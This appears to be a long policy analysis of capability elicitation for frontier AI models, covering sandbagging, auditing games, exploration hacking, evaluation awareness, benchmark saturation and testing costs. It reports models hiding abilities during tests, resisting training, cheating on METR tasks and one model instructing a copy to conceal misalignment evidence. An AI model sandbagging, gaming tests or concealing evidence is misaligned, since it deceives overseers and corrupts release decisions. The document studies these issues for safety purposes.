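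*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., ICML 2025) compared several methods on password-locked models: putting worked examples in the prompt, training the models not to refuse, and fine-tuning them on the task. The fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective, according to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026).

### The auditing games

In these experiments the researchers knew that the model was hiding something, which a real evaluator doesn't know. Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI therefore set up a contest. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

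Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, had about 70 billion parameters and hid their ability by answering like a model with 8 billion. The other three did not hide their ability, but the red team had given them features that might look suspicious. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models.

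| Model | What it did | Blue team's estimate that it was sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Hid nothing, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Hid nothing, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Hid nothing, but was a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

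The blue team classified one model correctly before training and two afterwards, which is worse than random guessing would be expected to do. After the first phase, it said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its percentage estimates probably overstate its confidence, because the rules rewarded estimates above 90% for sandbaggers and below 50% for other models.

Prompting misled the team most. Many prompts improved the harmless models as much as the sandbagging ones, and some prompts that helped were unrelated to the task. Training the models not to refuse recovered none of the hidden ability and mostly lowered their scores. It had worked in earlier studies, but those had often used training examples much closer to the test. The team also used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly identified Cedar,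 but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust the probes.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task recovered the full hidden ability of both sandbaggers. The blue team identified Cedar as a sandbagger this way but ran out of time to try the method on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points. The password raised the score by only 13 points, so the demonstration had evidently added more ability than the red team had hidden. Training on other tasks also helped with Cedar but made almost no difference to Oak, because Oak hid its ability selectively.

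The same method improved some of the harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the blue team remained suspicious of it. Recovering an ability is therefore easier than showing that a model had hidden it. Recovery is usually enough for a release decision, because the developer needs only the model's true score, but it is not enough to establish whether the model is deceiving the developer.

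This evidence about fine-tuning is encouraging but limited. Even if Cedar and Oak were a fair sample of sandbagging models, two successes out of two would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%. Both models also came from the same original model, and every task had a clear right answer.

### Resistance to reinforcement learning

Testers often have no good demonstrations of a dangerous task, so they use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model tries. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids actions that would score well, so the training cannot strengthen them.

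Jang and colleagues trained models with 14 billion parameters to perform below their ability in tests of coding and biology. The coding model's programs normally passed about 65% of checks, but only about 20% when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning failed to recover the ability of the version trained most thoroughly to underperform. The ability of a version with less of this training was much easier to elicit, and its score rose to two or three times the starting level.

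The biology experiment imitated OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, including a search tool. Reinforcement learning improved an ordinary model throughout. The resisting model improved only when it detected no sign of a test, and became less accurate when it detected one, even though the training rewarded accuracy. A tester who saw only those less accurate results could easily conclude that the model had reached the limit of its knowledge.

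Supervised fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability in both cases. Ten training steps were enough on the main biology test, and about 100 on the coding tasks. The coding demonstrations came from a smaller model, which seems to conflict with the poor results that Greenblatt and colleagues got from a weak demonstrator. The results probably differ because Jang and colleagues kept only the smaller model's good answers. If so, testers who can tell which answers are right can sometimes do without an expert demonstrator.

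Models were less able to resist the training when a task had several separate checks than when it was a multiple-choice question, because the training could reward partial successes. Testers could use tasks with several checks without any new research.

Jang and colleagues could also detect their resisting models fairly easily, using a second model that could tell the resisting models' answers from those of weaker models performing as well as they could. But the resisting models had learned to reason openly about underperforming, whereas the blue team in the auditing game searched Cedar's transcripts and found nothing suspicious.

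It is less clear whether a leading model would resist without special training. Jang and colleagues gave such models varying amounts of information about a supposed training run, and sometimes warned them that high ability would lead to shutdown or retraining. When the models received the most information, including a suggested way to underperform, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro fell by up to 58 percentage points and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 45. When told only that they were in training, the models rarely engaged in exploration hacking.

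Exploration hacking was more common when the models discovered the information in files. Across 12 models, an AI judge classified 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the most information and 17.9% when they contained the least. The rates varied widely between models, and many models that reasoned about the training didn't underperform. The researchers concluded that current models can do this but are seldom inclined to.

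### The argument for fine-tuning as a remedy

According to Redwood Research, fine-tuning can rule out sandbagging only if three conditions hold. The training tasks must be similar enough to the test tasks that a model that sandbags on one set would also sandbag on the other. The training signal must penalize sandbagging, and the training must then eliminate it.

The training tasks may not resemble the test tasks because testers have so few tasks. Suppose they have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five chosen at random and test it on the other five. If the model hides only its ability to collude with other AI systems, there is a 50% chance that collusion is among the test tasks and therefore missing from the training. Oak's selective sandbagging caused this difficulty.

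The testers could instead train the model on every task, but that might teach it the answers. In the auditing game, most models scored nearly perfectly at noughts and crosses after training on one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same moves. A model may also distinguish human demonstrations from its own writing, and learn to imitate the demonstrations while still underperforming when it writes its own answers. Redwood suggests mixing human and AI text within each demonstration so that the model can't predict which is coming next.

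The weakest part of the argument is the requirement that training penalize underperformance, because this depends on how well people can demonstrate or judge the task. If the best human demonstration is worse than what the model could do, a model that copies it perfectly is still underperforming. If people mark the model's answers instead, they must be able to tell a mediocre answer from an excellent one. Otherwise the training rewards both, or teaches the model to exploit the markers' mistakes.

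Redwood Research thinks extra time can make up for much of the difficulty of checking a model's work. A person can spend a week checking what an AI agent produced in five minutes, so a model might have to be far better than people in general before graders can no longer judge its work. But a model can become far better than people at one particular task much sooner.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) examines a model that searches code for security flaws and withholds the ones that are hard to find. A human reviewer or a weaker AI model usually checks such work without a list of the actual flaws. A reviewer who would have missed a flaw can't penalise the model for leaving it out. A model might instead hide a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions, which poses the same problem for elicitation.

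The obstacle is much smaller for hacking, where testers can grade exploits automatically, than for biological experiment plans or AI safety research proposals.

A model may keep holding back even when the training signal is good. Redwood Research expects models to learn easily, from a few examples, not to sandbag, and the password experiments support this. But if a model holds back on only one training task in a thousand, correcting this would raise its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Training would therefore put little pressure on the model to change, even though that one task may be the dangerous one.

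Reinforcement learning adds the problem of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reinforce. Redwood proposes that people suggest a promising strategy, check that the model really tries it, and write a demonstration themselves if the attempt is suspiciously poor. This seems sensible, but it again needs people who know what a good attempt looks like. Redwood also mentions that a very advanced model might interfere with supervised training, but Redwood doesn't know whether this is possible.

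A developer that can't justify fine-tuning might argue instead that its model is unlikely to be sandbagging. Redwood Research notes that a model which held back on only a few tasks would have oddly uneven scores, while one that held back on many would be working against all the engineers trying to improve it. This argument is reasonable where testers can predict what the scores should be. Redwood also thought the models of the time could barely reason about sandbagging, but the results of Jang and colleagues make this much less reassuring.

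### Recognising a test and underperforming in it

There is good evidence that models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that each generation of its models is better at this (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). Newer models notice made-up data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

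Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, says its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers can detect. The company also says that a model could sandbag on dangerous capability tests, though this is only a claim about what could happen.

Models do sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting but illegitimate shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. Mentioning the benchmark made little difference to Fable 5.1. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

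In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to safety warnings in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

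Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the evaluation's real purpose raised its score substantially, while telling it a wrong purpose lowered its score substantially. So the models seem to have got low scores largely because they misunderstood what the testers wanted.

Both studies measured propensities, and neither shows that a model hid a skill. The evidence on capability tests is weaker. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research and describes the effects on behaviour as mixed. It cites Li and colleagues, who found models more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations, and Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that when open-weight models said they were in a test, this had only a limited effect on their behaviour on benchmarks.

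The OpenAI study may still matter for capability testing, because a model that mistakes a hacking exercise for a test of whether it will refuse could score low without intending to deceive anyone. Stating the purpose of the test clearly would be an easy precaution, and testers could measure whether it changes the score.

Anthropic has looked directly for sandbagging on dangerous capability tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, it had another model grade 1,000 transcripts for refusals, deliberate mistakes and similar signs, according to *Sandbagging*, a summary of the company's checks. Of these, 597 came from a helpful-only version working on biology. Anthropic had earlier run a check it called "lightweight" on 1,000 samples from Opus 4.6. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* objects that such checks rely on a model revealing its intentions in its visible reasoning. Anthropic thought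 a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. Cedar shows that transcripts can look innocent, but only because a red team had worked to make them so. The checks are worth running to catch clumsy sandbagging, but passing them is weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging skilfully.

None of this work documents a leading model that hid a dangerous ability in an ordinary capability test without special training or prompting. That is only mildly reassuring, because testers have no reliable way to notice when a model does this.

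Reviews of Anthropic's reports show how hard it is to be confident about a model's safety before release. METR (2026) examined the company's case that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage and found several of its claims weak without further analysis. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. METR's own confidence came partly from the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field, and a developer can't have that kind of evidence before release.

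### Better methods or less reliance on tests

Some people conclude from this evidence that sandbagging is the strongest reason to fund elicitation methodology, because repeating the same tests won't stop a model from underperforming. There is also a legal reason, since the EU's Code of Practice requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging (Apollo Research, 2026), and companies will need some way to show that theirs do.

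The earlier worked example gives a sense of how much a remedy could be worth. Suppose a test detects 90% of dangerous models that cooperate and none that sandbag, and let s be the chance that a dangerous model sandbags. The overall detection rate is

d = 0.9(1 − s)

If s is 10%, the detection rate falls to 81% and the value of the test falls from 6.2 to 4.6, so a method that always defeated sandbagging would be worth 1.6. If s is above about 38%, the test is worthless without such a method, which would then be worth the full 6.2. Nobody has a good estimate of s, but it may well be higher for more capable models. If so, the test would become less reliable as it became more important.

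The other conclusion is that developers shouldn't base important decisions on behavioural tests at all. Redwood Research acknowledges that researchers can check an elicitation method only against abilities they already know how to bring out. They can't build a stress test for an ability that nobody can elicit. A sufficiently capable model might also sandbag in the stress test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy analysis, recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving outside evaluators meaningful access and strengthening safeguards after release. OpenAI now also says that fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial audits together give stronger evidence than any one of them alone, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026).

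Which conclusion is more persuasive depends on whether testers can recognise a good answer. If they can, fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations is already a promising remedy, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it now. This would require demonstrations, computing time and, for outside evaluators, permission to train the model, but probably not a large research programme.

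The case for research is strongest when testers can't recognise a good answer, because they then need new methods. But this research is also the least certain to succeed, and a developer with a model to release next month can't wait for it.

More auditing games would be a good start. The blue team's work in the final game took 240 person-hours, so a funder could pay for many repetitions with different original models and tasks that have no clear right answer. Some games could limit the blue team to reinforcement learning, or to demonstrations from people less skilled than the model. The results would start to show how often each method succeeds, which ten models and one blue team were too few to show.

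## The objection that methods go out of date

A method that detects hidden abilities in this year's models may miss them in next year's. Critics of large investment can argue more generally that AI changes too quickly for elicitation research to be much use. This argument combines three claims that need different evidence. Techniques may stop helping because new models do the same things without them. Test sets may stop measuring anything because models can solve even the hardest tasks in them. And results may go out of date because people find ways to get more out of a model after its release and because newer models replace it.

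### Techniques that new models no longer need

Prompts that tell a model to think step by step have lost much of their value, now that developers train models to do this. Elaborate scaffolding may be losing value too. In 2026, METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the agent programs that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to programmers, and found no clear advantage over its simpler scaffolds. Even UK AISI, which favours elicitation research, describes current methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks".

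This is limited evidence that scaffolding has stopped mattering. METR used mostly software tasks and compared one competent scaffold with another, so its results don't show how the same models would do with a poor one. *Frontier Lag* points the other way, reporting that a step down in scaffolding leaves 53% of a model's performance and a step down in tools leaves 69%. But each comparison also switches to a different model, so nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from the scaffold or the tools. A better test would run several successive models on the same tasks, with and without the same technique, to see how quickly the benefit shrinks.

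The benefit of an elicitation method may also grow before it shrinks. For example, GPT-4 Turbo was much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at using Project Naptime's tools.

Wording still matters in 2026. Models still seem to need a prompt that makes the rules and the purpose clear, even if they may no longer need one that teaches them to reason. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) wrote that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models the real purpose of a safety test raised their scores substantially.

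Later tests remain just as accurate when a model no longer needs a technique, because the gap it closed has disappeared, though the funder gets less for its money. Testers are misled when they keep an old set-up that holds a new model back, as small token budgets did in hacking tests.

### Tests that models outgrow

The claim about test sets has much stronger support, and METR's tasks are the best example. METR expresses a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that measuring this requires both tasks the model can solve and harder ones it can't.

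METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so it was difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. By May METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", because just 5 of its 228 tasks were that long.

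GPT-5.6 Sol then caused a problem that longer tasks alone wouldn't solve. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. It counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

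| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. An attempt that succeeds by cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, and excluding such attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks. METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the measurement did little to support the conclusion it was meant to inform.

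Other test sets have gone out of date faster than their makers expected. *Think Fast* measures time horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra came close to the top of the suite, with a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same problem had begun to appear in biology by early 2025, when Open Philanthropy noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat people in two of the five categories of LAB-Bench, which government institutes were using to test models before release.

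Testers can replace tasks that models have outgrown. METR did so in November 2026, when it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

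At that rate the new tasks won't last long either. If the longest tasks in a suite take R times as long as the best model's current horizon, models will reach the top of it in

3.6 × log₂ R months

Tasks that take a person eight work weeks, for instance, are eight times as long as Astra's horizon, and models' horizons would reach that length in about 11 months. The estimates would become unreliable well before then, as they did for Opus 4.6.

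This is a strong reason to expect continual spending on new tasks. It is a weaker objection to research into elicitation methods, since a method can remain useful when the tasks change. How to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a question of method that METR would face again with harder tasks.

### Results that expire

A model can become more capable after its release even if nobody retrains it. GPT-4 Turbo scored near zero on Meta's hacking tests, but two months later Project Naptime got a much higher score from the same model. In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked which improvements in prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning should lead developers to retest a released model, and how to tell reliably that such an improvement had occurred.

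A result can also remain true of the models it describes after people have moved on to other models. Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to the steps in producing a virus. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and because only about nine people completed the sequence, the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit from the models.

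By the time the results appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same month. According to METR figures reported by Lee, the time horizon had risen from 3 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Those figures measure performance on software tasks, so they don't show that the newer models would help a novice more in a laboratory, though the trial can't rule that out. The trial's design is much more useful now than its result, because researchers could repeat it with current models and compare the results.

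*Frontier Lag*, an audit first published in May 2026 and revised in September, suggests that such delays are common. It identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and compared the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the 12,668 papers where this was possible, the strongest model tested trailed the best one publicly available at the time of the test by a median of 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

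The true gap may be much smaller. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the test date, so the researchers had to estimate most of the dates. For the 746 papers that stated the date and used a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The researchers also didn't repeat any tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

Incomplete reporting makes the problem worse. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. Someone who reads such a paper a year later can't judge whether its result still applies. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item reporting checklist, which would take little effort to adopt and wouldn't depend on any particular model.

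### Testing again after release

Testers can replace an expired result by testing again, but they need to interpret the new result carefully. In January 2026, METR retested existing models on a larger set of tasks with new testing infrastructure (METR, 2026). The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes came from the new tasks and infrastructure. A tester who wants to know whether better elicitation has made an old model more dangerous therefore has to keep the tasks the same, or run the old and new methods side by side.

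A new assessment can build on an earlier one. When METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it started from its earlier conclusion that incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks. It then looked for important changes in the model's architecture, training incentives and access, and found none that mattered to those risks. Checking for changes in this way can extend an assessment to a successor model. It is less useful when an outsider discovers a much better way to use the original model, since the developer may have changed nothing.

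Regular retesting also requires more capacity than testers now have. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may not measure a model until some time after its release, and may skip some releases. Fixed intervals are a poor guide to when a test is due. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples in six months, the retesting interval Anthropic adopted in 2024.

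It might work better to base the decision to retest a model on elicitation results. Testers could try each promising new technique on a small set of tasks and repeat the full evaluation if the score rose by more than the safety margin. They would still miss techniques that attackers kept secret, and retesting does little for models with published weights. A funder also has to compare the cost of retesting with that of other protections.

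### What a method is worth over several generations

Suppose a method costs 3 units to develop and is worth 1 unit on the first model. If it keeps a fraction r of its value with each new generation of models, its total value is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If each generation keeps half the method's value from the previous one, the total is 2 and the method is a loss. If each keeps 80%, the total is 5 and the method gains more than it cost, though it doesn't recover that cost until the fifth model. The method breaks even if each generation keeps two-thirds of the value.

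A single rate can be misleading, because parts of a method age at different speeds. Suppose 0.7 of the initial value comes from prompts, which keep only 20% of their value per generation. The other 0.3 comes from a way of checking the quality of the elicitation, which keeps 95%. The whole method is worth 0.425 on the second model. Someone who expected it to go on losing value at that rate would predict a total of 1.7 and refuse to pay for it. The real total is

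0.7 / (1 − 0.2) + 0.3 / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 6.9

Nearly all of that comes from the check. But the method has returned only 2 units after four models and doesn't recover its cost until the ninth. A funder who expects the most dangerous models to arrive within the next few generations should give little weight to benefits that come later.

Rising stakes partly offset this loss. If more dangerous models make good release decisions 50% more valuable with each generation, a method that keeps only half its effectiveness each generation keeps 75% of its value. The total is then 4, enough to justify the cost. So the dispute is largely about which parts of elicitation methodology last, and whether they provide enough of the benefit soon enough.

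### The parts that might last

Defenders of the research reply that prompts matter less than its other products, such as protocols, statistical methods, curves of performance against effort, ways to measure detection rates and testing infrastructure. They expect these other products to outlast any particular model.

UK AISI's standardised elicitation experiments are the most direct attempt to produce knowledge that stays useful as models change. Its protocol requires researchers to decide in advance how they will analyse an experiment, guard against test answers leaking into the development data, and record results in a common format. These rules should apply to a 2028 model as well as to a current one. The advice on designing prompts and scaffolds is more likely to go out of date. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms and has a working group to coordinate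 them.

The institute has not shown that the protocol works better than what researchers did before, and its account of the protocol contains no experimental results. The institute could test the protocol by having some teams use it while others work as they normally would, then repeating the comparison on the next generation of models. The institute also considers elicitation experiments a promising way to forecast future capabilities, but this has not yet been shown to work.

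Statistical methods have a better record. METR introduced its time-horizon method in March 2025 and kept it when it replaced its tasks and infrastructure ten months later. This is some evidence for the defenders, although it also shows that infrastructure may not last as long as they expect. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) then reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time they take people. Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The reanalysis produced more accurate estimates without new test runs.

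Better statistics can also show how little can be concluded from a figure. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend may therefore be reliable enough for planning, but a developer deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold needs the horizon itself, which is less reliable.

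Curves of performance against effort are newer. UK AISI has drawn them for token budgets, and METR has proposed one for money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each, and their estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

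Such a measure can keep working after a pass-or-fail test has reached its ceiling, because it records how much each model improves the result. But METR has tried it on only one problem, and the estimate of human costs is very uncertain. The contestants had also already made the program about 33 times as fast, so further gains were hard to find. It is too early to know whether the method will last.

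Research on sandbagging tests more directly how well elicitation techniques last. Supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations has kept working for about two years, but training models not to refuse, which once looked promising, failed in the auditing game. None of these experiments used a leading 2026 model or measured how much effectiveness a technique lost from one model generation to the next, which a funder would need to know for the calculation above.

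### Letting AI agents do the work

If AI agents could elicit other models' capabilities, they could look for new prompts and scaffolds whenever a developer finished a model, so it would matter less that the old ones go out of date. This would weaken the case for paying people to develop techniques, but testers would still need a reliable way to check the agents' work.

Agents can already do some of the related tasks. ErnestScribbler had AI write nearly all the code for the reanalysis of METR's data, and Kirgis and colleagues had language models look for wrongly marked attempts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of its research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks lasting four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

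AI agents are much less dependable at building tests. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 29% of those that involved creating environments for training and evaluating models. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so the trend over time may not reflect ability alone. As part of its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful.

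These results concern building tests more than elicitation, and elicitation may be easier to automate. An agent that tries a hundred scaffolds on a hacking test can see which one scores highest, whereas judging a new evaluation takes expertise that is harder to turn into a score. But an agent that only tries to raise the score may cheat instead of finding better ways to elicit the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when it was the model under test. METR also mentions incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which that model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A developer would be unwise to let such a model test its successor without supervision.

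Testers could use an auditing game to check an automated system, just as they could with a human team. An agent could repeat the game far more often than people could, provided the testers prepared the models and kept the answers out of its reach.

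## What elicitation costs and what the money could buy instead

Testers have to buy computing time, hire experts, recruit volunteers for some trials and run dangerous tests somewhere secure. Testing also takes time, which costs money when a developer is waiting to release a model. Good public figures exist only for the price of computing, so estimates of the other costs are rough. AI agents may one day make elicitation cheap.

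### Longer tasks need more tokens

UK AISI has compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. It used 211 of METR's software tasks, with results from 20 models, and 78 of its own hacking puzzles, with results from 11. The relationship is a power law. If h is the human time, and k and a are constants fitted to the data, the number of tokens needed is about

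k × hᵃ

The exponent a was roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The pattern held even though the institute counted only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. The institute infers that each task requires some minimum number of tokens, and that wasteful agents are only part of the explanation.

The institute estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These figures are only a rough guide, because they rise faster than the fitted exponent predicts. Even with an exponent of 1, an hour's work needs only 60 times as many tokens as a minute's, so the figures are consistent only if "thousands" means hundreds of thousands. The top of the range is consistent with a result on MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which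 models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

The data cover only hacking and software, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. Still, the trend explains why a fixed token limit leads testers to underestimate models most on the longest tasks, where models run out of tokens first. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

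It also means testing gets more expensive as models improve. In tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the institute had estimated that time horizons in hacking were doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the tasks at the edge of models' ability become about six times as long each year and need roughly 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens. Falling token prices would offset some, perhaps all, of this increase.

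### The price of a very large test

When UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular, its partner in the study, limited the number of steps instead, and some of its hardest puzzles cost nearly $100 per run. At $10 per run, running each of 100 tasks ten times would cost $10,000.

Now suppose a tester raises the limit a hundredfold, to 5 billion tokens, and the average cost rises in proportion. The institute's earlier example, in which a model reaches 30% at 50 million tokens, implies a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If that continued, the results would be:

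| Token limit per attempt | Average cost per run | Cost of 1,000 runs | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $10 | $10,000 | 30% | $33 |
| 500 million | $100 | $100,000 | 48% | $209 |
| 5 billion | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 66% | $1,515 |

The first doubling beyond 50 million tokens costs an extra $10,000, while the last costs an extra $500,000 for the same 5.4-point gain. Nobody has shown that success keeps rising this far. Many runs would probably finish before reaching the limit, which would make the test cheaper, but if every run used its full allowance at the highest price the institute paid, the bill would approach $6 million.

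The last column shows the cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult puzzles it is high at small token budgets, because agents rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as agents use tokens on attempts they have already ruined. Evaluators can avoid paying for unproductive tokens by finding the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. That seems sensible for routine tests, but it is a poor reason to stop at that budget when the threat is a state, which might gladly pay $1,500 for a working attack.

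Testers with a fixed budget must also choose between longer attempts and more attempts. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, a success rate estimated from ten attempts has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 14 percentage points, and halving that error takes 40 attempts.

### Experts, volunteers and secure facilities

Expert time can easily cost more than computing. DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre, has 600 questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated them and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. If each question took five hours of expert time at $150 an hour (both invented figures), the questions alone would cost $450,000, 45 times as much as the 1,000 cheap runs above.

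UK AISI's budget gives a rough guide to the cost of research into elicitation methods, as distinct from the cost of building a test. The institute reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, which is at most £660,000 for each of them. This overestimates what a researcher costs, because the money also has to cover other staff, grants and any computing the institute buys. At that rate, a standing group of a dozen elicitation researchers would cost about £8 million a year.

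Money alone may not be enough to hire skilled staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that an expanded American centre would need special hiring powers as well as competitive pay, since it would compete with AI companies for the same people. METR has had an easier time hiring. Its *June 2026 progress report* credits "generous support from donors" when listing its new researchers, some of them from leading PhD programmes.

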